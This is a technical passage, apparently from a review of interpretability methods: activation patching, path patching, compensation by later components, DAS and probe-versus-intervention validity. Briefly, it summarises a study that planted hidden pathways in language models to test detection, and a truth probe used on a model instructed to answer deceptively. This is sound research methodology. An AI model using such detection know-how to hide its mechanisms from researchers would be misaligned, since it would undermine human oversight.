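Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject, they detected only one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, they found all three with almost every method they tried. A narrow change makes a result easier to interpret, but it can hide parts of the circuit. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' ranking, noising with prompts that only swap names would leave all four Induction Heads out of the top 26. One of those heads ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

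The logit difference is usually the best metric because components that raise the logits of both names equally don't affect it. Probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to distinguish that head from others, although the head stood out clearly when measured by logit difference. Accuracy is cruder still because it changes only when a patch moves one answer past another.

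The logit difference can also be misleading. In the earlier example, a patch that destroyed all information about the names would move the logit difference from −1.0 to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately. A patch that restores information should raise the right answer's logit, not just lower the wrong answer's.

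These methods papers date from 2023 and 2024, but much of their advice is still current. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use matched prompts and the logit difference as standard in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Circuits they found using activations from matched prompts did better than those they found using mean ablation. The researchers expected some advantage because they also used matched prompts to score the circuits.

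Exact patching needs a separate run for every site or connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate many effects at once, and a refined version performed best overall in the benchmark. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its circuits had an error score of 0.02, compared with 0.49 for exact patching of individual connections and 0.72 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. Testing connections one at a time also can't predict the effect of changing many together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition based on the benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from discarding components with unstable effects.

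Controls help show that an effect is specific to the circuit. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. One takes the donor activations from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens, so any remaining effect must come from content that doesn't depend on those tokens. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit.

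### Path patching

Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of a site, while path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from that site. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example where this difference matters. Component A might affect the model's output only through component B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A and adjusts the strength of the signal. Patching A and B separately can give the same results in both cases. Patching only the direct path from A to the output changes the answer only if A has a direct effect.

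Testing a single path can also miss effects that travel by other routes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared removing a group of retrieval heads altogether with removing only their direct input to selected backup heads. The backup heads contributed more after the full ablation, but their contribution barely changed or fell slightly when they lost only the direct input. Their response to the full ablation must therefore depend on other routes through the model.

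### Activations outside the normal range

A patch can put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that lie within a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the activations on two prompts are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), outside the circle. Replacing the whole activation avoids this at the patched site, but the new activation may still conflict with activations elsewhere in the model. In an IOI prompt, one site might indicate that Mary is the repeated name while every other site indicates John.

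Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In the pernicious case, a patch can produce the predicted answer through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways did nothing on the benchmark prompts but could activate when an intervention pushed the model out of its normal range. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to tell exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

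Measuring the distance from a patched activation to the nearest natural one failed to identify interventions that worked through a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", this measure had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, so these interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than those that worked properly. Liu and Chen had more success with a test that limits each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears. This test reached an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

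In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring for ordinary patching in these models, although the test would miss unnatural combinations of normal values. Liu and Chen found more suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but they used a learned intervention that they had deliberately kept away from the main signal.

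### Compensation by later components

Later components can make up for an ablation, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do. Part of this compensation happens without backup components. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a quantity proportional to the stream's size. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that ablating a head tends to reduce this quantity, which amplifies the remaining contributions to the stream. If the quantity falls from 10 to 9, each of them grows by 11%.

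Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later neuron that reads its output subtracts 0.5. If we ablate the first neuron, the second stops subtracting, so the total falls by 1.5 instead of 2. This looks like compensation, although the second neuron follows the same rule as before the ablation.

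They tested this on true and false statements in four models. In each, they found one or two neurons that together accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. They varied the dose at these neurons and measured the contribution E of later components, predicting that

E(λ) = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants for each component. A backup that switched on only after damage would show a threshold instead of a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Ahmad and colleagues had selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so these proportions may not apply to other components.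 In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all of them as opponents.

Such opposition may be common even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The reversal grew stronger when the researchers increased the earlier layer's contribution. Ablating a layer in these models would therefore remove part of the next layer's correction, so the measured effect would understate what the ablated layer had written. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so its backup heads need a different explanation.

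Compensation usually hides only part of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it made up for about 70% of the loss, which would still leave a visible drop. Ablating components in groups can expose the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one backup head normally lowered the logit difference, with a score of −0.36, but scored +0.24 after they corrupted the Name Mover Heads.

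### Redundant copies in in-context learning

Information can also survive an intervention because the model already holds it in several places. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports a clear example from in-context learning, a model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt. Cheng and Zhang tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on eight tasks, such as writing a word in capitals or repeating it. Each prompt contained five demonstrations of a task, followed by a new input.

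A probe that assigned each activation to the task with the nearest average activation identified the task with 100% accuracy at the last demonstration token from layer 4 onwards. Cheng and Zhang then tried to make the model switch tasks. They averaged the activations at one position over ten prompts for a source task, inserted the average as the model processed a prompt for a different target task, and counted a transfer if the model performed the source task.

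Patching a single position never produced a transfer. The tests covered the last demonstration token and the first token of the new input in all 28 layers, and a separator token in layer 14. Setting the last demonstration token to zero in layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100%, and adding noise to it had no effect in any layer.

When Cheng and Zhang patched all the demonstration tokens together in layer 8, the model switched from repeating words to capitalising them in 96% of 50 trials. The model therefore relies on the demonstrations as a group, and patching one position failed because the others still indicated the original task. That failure doesn't show that the model ignores the task information at the demonstrations. *PatchLens* (2026), a patching tool for non-experts, teaches a similar mistaken inference, that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information "was encoded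 elsewhere".

Suppose a model performs whichever task most of the 19 output tokens in its demonstrations indicate. If all 19 indicate the same task, erasing or replacing any one still leaves 18 that indicate it, so no single token is necessary to keep the task or sufficient to change it. Replacing all 19 changes the task. The real results roughly followed this pattern, although a bare majority usually wasn't enough. Across three pairs of tasks, replacing up to seven output tokens produced a transfer in at most 1% of cases, replacing ten did so in 10%, and replacing all of them, about 19, did so in 90%.

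Cheng and Zhang read this threshold as a sign of low redundancy, with each output token contributing necessary information. That is hard to reconcile with the noise experiment, in which damaging one position didn't hurt performance. In a transfer experiment, every unpatched token still supports the original task, so the threshold measures how much of that support the patch must overcome. The joint patch also doesn't prove that the model uses any particular token, such as the last one. To test that, a researcher could patch all the other tokens and check whether also patching that one changes the result.

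The 96% figure comes from one compatible pair of tasks. Patching only the output tokens of the demonstrations worked in 94% of trials for that pair, but in an average of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs. Patching every demonstration token worked in at least half of trials for only seven pairs. Where patching every token fails, we can't infer anything about redundancy from a failure at one position. The original pair also transferred in three other small models, in 40% to 90% of the ten trials run on each.

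For the new input, the type of intervention can change the conclusion. Adding strong noise to the input's first token reduced accuracy by 53% to 100% in layers 0 to 14, so Cheng and Zhang call this position necessary for identifying the task. But replacing the same token's layer 14 activation with an average from another task left accuracy at 93%. The noise may have harmed the model by pushing it outside its normal range or by destroying the word it was supposed to transform. In either case, the drop in accuracy would be weak evidence about the task information at that position.

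The successful patch replaced all 3,072 dimensions at every demonstration token, including the words, the answer format and anything else stored there, so it doesn't show what kind of information caused the switch. Transfer fell to 0% between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop added, which suggests that much of what the patch transferred was the output format. Cheng and Zhang favour this explanation, but separating the format from the task would require patching only selected directions within each activation.

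## Intervening only on the part that carries the variable

A probe and a whole-activation patch can both succeed at a site even if they rely on different parts of the activation. For instance, the activations in the four-prompt example could have a third coordinate equal to the second, so that both are 1 when John is the repeated name and −1 when Mary is. A probe that reads only the second coordinate is always right. If a later component reads only the third, patching in the whole activation from a prompt that repeats the other name changes the model's answer, even though the model never uses the direction the probe found. To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, a researcher has to change only that part of the activation.

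### Donor prompts that differ only in the task variable

The simplest remedy is to choose the donor prompt carefully. Patching prompt 2 into prompt 1, for example, changes the repeated name but keeps the store. This needs no probe and no assumption about directions.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patched activations between prompts that differed only in name order to isolate the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 small. One prompt was "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and its partner began "Then, John and Mary" instead. The correct answer to both is Mary. The S-Inhibition Heads steer later heads away from the repeated name's first position, so patching the partner's position signal into the first prompt should make the model avoid Mary and answer John. Neither prompt produces John on its own, so a successful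 patch can't simply have copied the partner's answer. Replacing the whole residual stream at the final token after layer 8 produced the predicted wrong answer in 54.8% of cases.

Choosing the donor prompt carefully controls how the prompts differ, but not which part of the activation carries the difference. In the three-coordinate example, patching the activation from prompt 2 into prompt 1 changes the second and third coordinates together, so it can't show which one the model uses.

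### Removing or swapping the component along a direction

Let v be the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length 1. The component of an activation h along v is v·h. A researcher can remove it by computing h − (v·h)v, or replace it with the donor's value:

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_donor − v·h_base) v

The part of the activation at right angles to v keeps its value from the base run. The table shows this swap applied to prompt 1 from the original example, whose activation is (10, 1).

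| Direction v | Donor | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Prompt 4: other place, other name | (0, −2) | (10, −1) |
| (0, 1) | Prompt 3: other place, same name | (0, 0) | (10, 1) |
| (10, 1)/√101 | Prompt 4: other place, other name | (−20, −2) | (−10, −1) |
| (10, 1)/√101 | Prompt 2: same place, other name | (−0.2, −0.02) | (9.8, 0.98) |

Swapping along (0, 1) with a donor that differs in both variables changes only the name and gives exactly prompt 2's activation. A probe trained only on prompts 1 and 4 learns the direction (10, 1)/√101, which mostly encodes the place. Swapping along that direction with prompt 4 as the donor is the same as patching the whole activation, so the answer could still change. Using prompt 2 as the donor reveals the problem, because the name coordinate then moves by 0.02 instead of 2.

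Removal is a weaker test than a swap because the expected result is only a drop in performance, not a particular new answer. It also relies on zero being neutral. This holds in the example, where zero is halfway between the two names, but in general removal has the same problem as zero ablation.

### Learning the direction from interventions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions from the effects of interventions, without using a probe. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as "find the repeated name, then answer with the other one". As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the procedure, each training step then works as follows:

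1. Run the language model on a base prompt and a donor prompt, and rotate both activations with a learned rotation.
2. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base activation with the donor's, rotate back, and finish the run.
3. Compare the output with the answer that the causal model gives when its variable takes the donor's value.
4. Adjust the rotation to reduce the difference, leaving the language model's weights fixed.

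With k = 1, this is the swap formula with a learned v. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that DAS users must choose k in advance and then treat a low training loss as sufficient evidence that the network implements the causal model.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the language model gives the answer that the causal model predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used it to trace where the position signal reaches the final token in GPT-2 small. A single DAS direction scored about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads and 69% in the stream leaving it. Layer 8's attention therefore supplies much of the signal. No single head in the layer scored above 0%, but individual heads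 may still contribute, because the score counts only swaps that change the answer.

The score also depends on the donors. In the four-prompt example, suppose a later component reads the sign of the name coordinate. If every test donor differs from the base prompt only in the name, any direction within 45 degrees of the name coordinate scores 100%. Adding donors with a different place narrows this to about 3 degrees, because the difference in place is so much larger that even a slight tilt toward it can reverse the sign. Donors that differ only in the task variable are therefore suitable for patching whole activations but too lenient for testing a direction.

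### Why an accurate probe can find an unused direction

Regression chooses weights that predict a variable, but these needn't point in the direction the activation moves when the variable changes. Suppose the task variable T is 1 or −1 and the activation is (T + N, N), where N is a nuisance variable. The probe (1, −1) recovers T exactly by subtracting N. Changing T from 1 to −1 in the prompt would move the activation by (−2, 0), but a swap along the probe's direction moves it by (−1, 1). A later component that reads only the first coordinate would receive half the change.

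Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, identify a more severe problem, which affects probes trained without a penalty on large weights. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other. Ridge regression then gives each component the weight

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the penalty and n is the number of prompts. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0. In a sample of prompts, a component that has nothing to do with the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v √n), which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks.

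With 8,000 prompts and a target with a standard deviation of 1, an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1. A relevant component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets 0.25. Setting λ = 10,000 reduces these weights to about 0.0001 and 0.19.

Emneby and colleagues compared ordinary least squares, ridge regression and DAS on two models. The toy model was a four-layer transformer trained to predict sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends on the probability of each state given the sequence so far, which they could calculate exactly. They changed these probabilities along each method's directions and compared the model's output with the correct output. For Llama-2-7B, they used 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999 and took activations from layer 8 at the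 last token of each name. They swapped one direction between two people's activations and compared the model's predicted birth decade with the donor's true one. Intervention loss is the mean squared error in these comparisons.

| Model | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
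| Toy | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On Llama-2-7B, the better a method's direction predicted birth years, the worse it controlled the output. The least-squares probe predicted birth years best, but its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The DAS direction predicted them worst and controlled the output best. For the toy model, each method finds a plane instead of a single direction, and the table gives the larger of the two angles between planes.

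Testing on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. When the researchers held out 20% of the Llama prompts, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge loss barely changed, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem there. But on held-out sequences for the toy model, the least-squares probe still predicted about ten times better than ridge and still had almost no effect on the output. Sampling noise can't explain the main toy result, because the researchers fitted those probes on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. They leave open where the small remaining covariance comes from. In the toy model, one component held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight, but its variance was only about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be due to rounding errors.

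A swap along a direction with little variance barely moves the activation, so these results don't rule out that a much larger change could have an effect. But a change that large would take the activation outside its normal range, so it would be weak evidence about what the model normally uses. To check whether a combination of heavily weighted components might work where single ones failed, Emneby and colleagues confined DAS to the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama-2-7B. DAS found no direction with a meaningful effect. The largest component in Llama-2-7B had about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction, so ridge doesn't simply pick whatever varies most.

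Even the best directions gave only partial control. An intervention loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 for no intervention. Some of this error may arise because Llama-2-7B hasn't learned everyone's birth year. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its intervention loss, as they did. A researcher who does this should test the chosen probe on new interventions, because the selection builds in some agreement between the probe and the interventions used to choose it. The theory covers regression on numerical targets, but most probes are classifiers.

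### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

Swaps can also work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units, A, B and C. For an input x, the units' activations are x, 0 and x, and the output is 2B + C, so the network returns x. Only C carries the signal to the output. A varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. B is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

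We now swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that combines A and B equally. With a base input of 1 and a donor input of 5, the two runs differ by 4 in A, and the swap adds half of that difference to both A and B. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the donor's output, although neither A nor B passes on the signal in a normal run.

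Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on anything later. Although Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP in the IOI circuit, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a direction for name position in its hidden activations, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the logit difference each swap removed. When a swap removes more than 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name, as predicted.

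| What they swapped | MLP hidden activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the residual stream, they counted as disconnected the part that the three main Name Mover Heads don't use to direct their attention. Removing the disconnected part made little difference in the residual stream but removed most of the effect in the MLP. They even found a stronger MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the Name Mover Heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They consider the residual stream generally safer because everything that earlier layers write at a position passes through it.

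Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that natural activations also vary in directions that later weights map to zero, so a genuine direction can have a disconnected part too. In the three-unit network, the disconnected part of the direction for C is (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction for C fails the test even though it is clearly genuine.

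The calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than unit length. Makelov and colleagues define swaps with unit vectors, and rescaling the remaining vector to unit length makes the output exactly 5. (Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but wrongly conclude that it would make the shortfall larger.) The rescaled test doesn't show that Makelov and colleagues' method works, because the combination of A and B also passes it. Since the network has a single output, removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves the same vector, so we can't use this network to check whether the test works.

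Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Swapping the MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They correctly note that a swap could remove half the logit difference by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, but the logit difference in their example is only about 0.02. The average in Makelov and colleagues' experiment was about 3.5, so the MLP direction shifted it by roughly 1.6. Three such components together could change the answer.

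The two groups' measurements agree closely. Both found that a direction in the residual stream changes most answers (74.8% and 70%) and that a direction in the MLP changes about 4%. Patching the whole MLP moved the logit difference slightly the wrong way, so the success of one direction inside it is not evidence that the model normally sends the position signal through the MLP. Comparing each direction with its whole component is an easy check, but it isn't decisive. The residual-stream direction also did somewhat better than its whole activation, perhaps because the researchers had optimised it to.

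Less controversially, Wu and colleagues recommend training each direction on many examples and testing it on others, because a direction trained on a single pair of facts may only make the model return the donor's answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair in their second experiment, on factual recall.

### Removing one variable without disturbing others

An intervention on a direction can leave some of the task variable behind, or it can alter other variables. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both problems with validation probes, which they train on separate data from the probes that guide the intervention. Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's output and the intended output. Selectivity, which here has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's, is 1 minus the change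 in a probe for another variable, divided by the largest change possible. Reliability is their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose an intervention should change a subject from singular to plural. If the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the probability that another noun is plural falls from 0.95 to 0.57, selectivity is 1 − 0.38/0.95 = 0.6. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.72. This mean is low when either score is low, so an intervention that changes nothing has low reliability despite its perfect selectivity.

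Canby and colleagues tested sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb agrees with "boy", not "keys". They trained the validation probes on data in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were statistically independent, so that the probes wouldn't confuse one with the other. The table shows reliability in the final layer for three of their six methods, each at its best setting. INLP repeatedly trains linear probes and removes the directions they find. AlterRep moves the activation to the opposite side of those probes' decision boundaries. FGSM uses the gradient of a nonlinear probe to push the activation towards the other value.

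| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear removal) | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| AlterRep (linear change) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM (nonlinear change) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

With every method, stronger settings gave higher completeness but lower selectivity. The linear removal methods tended to be selective but incomplete, so when they have no effect on behaviour, the model may still be using the information they left behind. Stronger interventions generally changed the model's answers more, but the gradient methods had their largest effects at settings stronger than their most reliable ones, where selectivity was much lower. A researcher who looked only for the largest change in behaviour would have chosen an intervention that also disturbed the other noun.

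These scores share the weaknesses of probes. A gradient method is designed to fool one classifier, and its changes often fool similar classifiers too, so high completeness may overstate how much the information has changed. Canby and colleagues got similar results with linear validation probes, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it. They also measured behaviour only after intervening in the final layer, where the activation is about to determine the verb, so their results provide little evidence about how earlier components use the subject's number. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M and reports a new method with perfect completeness, though FGSM was more selective on one set of sentences.

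### Readable directions that gave little control

A swap or removal may have little effect because the direction, the site or the size of the intervention is wrong. Emneby and colleagues could attribute the small effect of the least-squares probe on Llama-2-7B to its direction, because DAS found a better direction at the same site with the same kind of swap. Two other studies from 2026 are harder to interpret.

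Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of learned directions called features, only a few of which are active at once. They removed 16 of its 16,384 features at a time, selecting them in different ways, and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False".

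| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| 16 features that rank highly for both alignment and output sensitivity | 12.1% |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the model's output is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Despite the paper's title, the probe's direction did affect the answers. Choosing features by their alignment with the probe failed because it ignores how active they are. Removing a feature that is inactive on a prompt changes nothing, however well it aligns. Size doesn't explain the weak result, because the best-aligned features made up more of the activation's length (13.9%) than the features that ranked highly on both measures (5.7%).

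Removing the whole direction left more than 80% of answers unchanged, so the model probably has other information to rely on. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that ranked highly on both measures switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of a causal role. But it could also mean that removal pushed the activation towards the value for "False" instead of a neutral one. A clearer test would be to swap the component between true and false statements and predict how the answers should change each way.

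They also considered a logistic probe, but its most heavily weighted features depended on the penalty. Under the strongest penalty, its top 30 features had an overlap of only 0.07 with those of the unpenalised probe (1 means identical), although training accuracy stayed at 98% or above at every penalty. This suggests that Emneby and colleagues' warning about regularisation also applies to classifiers.

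In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 4B uses the difference between "paper" gains or losses, which are still open, and realised ones, which are settled. People tend to take different risks in the two situations. Using 756 pairs of prompts, the researchers subtracted the average layer 18 activation for paper outcomes from the average for realised ones. The resulting direction correctly ordered 91.1% of 756 held-out pairs, 92.9% of 28 pairs written by another model, and 80.6% of 324 pairs of the prompts used to test behaviour, which asked for a bet or an investment.

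They then added multiples of the direction to the final token's activation while the model chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. At all five strengths, the median change in both answers was zero. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed the activation towards "realised", but it also rose by 12 francs when they pushed it towards "paper".

Walsh and Barkett argue that the intervention wasn't too weak, because even a weak push in the opposite direction should have reversed the effect. This argument is not strong, because if the model favours a few round numbers, small pushes in either direction may leave most answers unchanged, and the averages will then mostly reflect noise. It would be better to compare the pushes with the natural size of the signal, but the published figures can be read in two ways. Realised and paper prompts differed by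 an average of 417 along the direction in the training set. If the researchers had rescaled the direction to length 1 before measuring this, their strongest push, 150, was about a third of the natural difference. If they hadn't, the natural difference was about 20, the square root of 417, and even their weakest push was more than twice as large.

It is equally uncertain whether Walsh and Barkett intervened at the right site. They changed only the final token in one layer, so later attention heads could still have read the original information from earlier tokens, as heads probably did when Cheng and Zhang patched single positions. Walsh and Barkett also acknowledge that the direction may reflect a general contrast between open and closed situations rather than the information that matters for risk. The direction had a small effect on a different task, which suggests that it isn't entirely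 inert. When the model had to label each situation, pushing towards "realised" raised the share of "realised" labels from 14.0% to 19.8%, and pushing towards "paper" lowered it to 12.0%. These figures come from a slightly different version of the direction and from prompts that sometimes repeated the instructions.

Another possibility is that Gemma 3 4B makes the same wagers after paper and realised outcomes, in which case even a direction that carries the distinction perfectly should have no effect on them. The first step would be to check whether wagers differ within matched pairs of prompts. If they do, patching the whole layer 18 activation between the prompts of each pair would test whether that site affects the wagers, and training DAS there would test whether a better direction exists.

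## What each pairing of metrics supports

Circuit researchers often report two or more of these measurements and treat agreement as confirmation. A second result adds much support only if it would probably have come out differently had the claim been false. Probes, RSA and CKA can add only limited support to one another, for two reasons.

### Two networks with identical scores

Suppose two networks, A and B, are identical up to and including a certain site. A's later layers get the repeated name from that site, while B's get it from another token position and don't use the site. A probe score depends only on activations and labels, an RSA score only on activations and a target RDM, and a CKA score only on two sets of activations, so all three scores at the site are the same for A and B. But changing the name encoded there would change only A's answer. Any rule for combining the scores would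 therefore give the same result for both networks, and would be wrong about whether one of them uses the site.

Recording more activations doesn't solve the problem, because a site can store the same variable twice, as in the earlier three-coordinate example. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) writes such a site as (y, y). If network A passes on the first coordinate and network B passes on the second, the two can have the same activations everywhere and give the same answer to every prompt. Setting the first coordinate to zero would distinguish them, because only A's answer would change. Inspecting the weights would also distinguish them because, as *Mechanistic Validity* notes, weights can show whether a later component reads from the directions that hold a variable.

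In related work on transfer between tasks, *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that two tasks can produce identical activations but call for orthogonal updates to a model's final layer, because the updates also depend on the model's errors. One experiment kept the prompts the same and changed only the words the model had to answer with. A score based on activations alone identified the best task to train on first in 20% of cases, which was no better than chance, while a score that included the errors did so in 66.7%.

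The scores can still be some evidence of use, despite the two-network argument. If trained networks usually rely on information that is easy to read, a high probe score makes use more likely. But researchers would need interventions to find out how often networks rely on such information.

### Three calculations from one matrix

The second argument is that probes, RSA and CKA can all be calculated from the Gram matrix of inner products, K = HHᵀ, where H holds the activations with one row per prompt and each column's mean subtracted. The three measurements are then

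ridge probe: prediction = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

Euclidean RSA: D_ij = √(K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij)

linear CKA: tr(KK′) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

Here y holds the training labels with their mean subtracted, k holds the inner products of a new prompt's activations with those of the training prompts, and K′ is the Gram matrix of the other set of activations. The first formula gives the same predictions as the ridge solution in the section on probes, because (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀ equals Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

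In the four-prompt example, the first row of K is 101, 99, −99, −101. The distance between prompts 1 and 2 is √(101 + 101 − 198) = 2, as before. If we label the repeated name as y = (1, −1, 1, −1), multiplying K by y gives 4y, so the ridge probe predicts each label multiplied by 4/(4 + λ). The CKA between the activations and the labels is 16/(400.02 × 4) = 0.01. The probe is always right because dividing by 4 + λ compensates for the name's small variance, but CKA doesn't correct for this, so the place dominates its score.

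*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains CKA in terms of probes. Suppose we choose a random target, fit a linear readout to predict it from each set of activations, with a penalty only on the size of the readout's weights, and compare the predictions. Linear CKA is the agreement between these predictions, averaged over all such targets and rescaled so that its maximum is 1, whereas a probe tests one chosen variable.

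RSA and CKA are even more closely related. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proves that they give the same number if RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, subtracts the row and column means from each RDM, and compares the RDMs by cosine similarity. The proof doesn't cover RSA with rank correlations, but that version also depends only on distances, which are computed from K.

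Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte's *Representational models* shows that the same matrix also determines how well any feature can be decoded from noisy brain recordings. This holds if the noise is Gaussian, independent across channels and equally strong in each, and if the readout can combine all the channels.

The three measurements are therefore only partly independent. They can disagree, as the four prompts show, so each can add information. But if the prompts confound two variables, or the researcher records the wrong token position, the error enters K and can affect all three. If the researcher rescales the coordinates for the probe but not for RSA, the two methods use different matrices, but any confound in the prompts remains in both.

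### The cost of dependence

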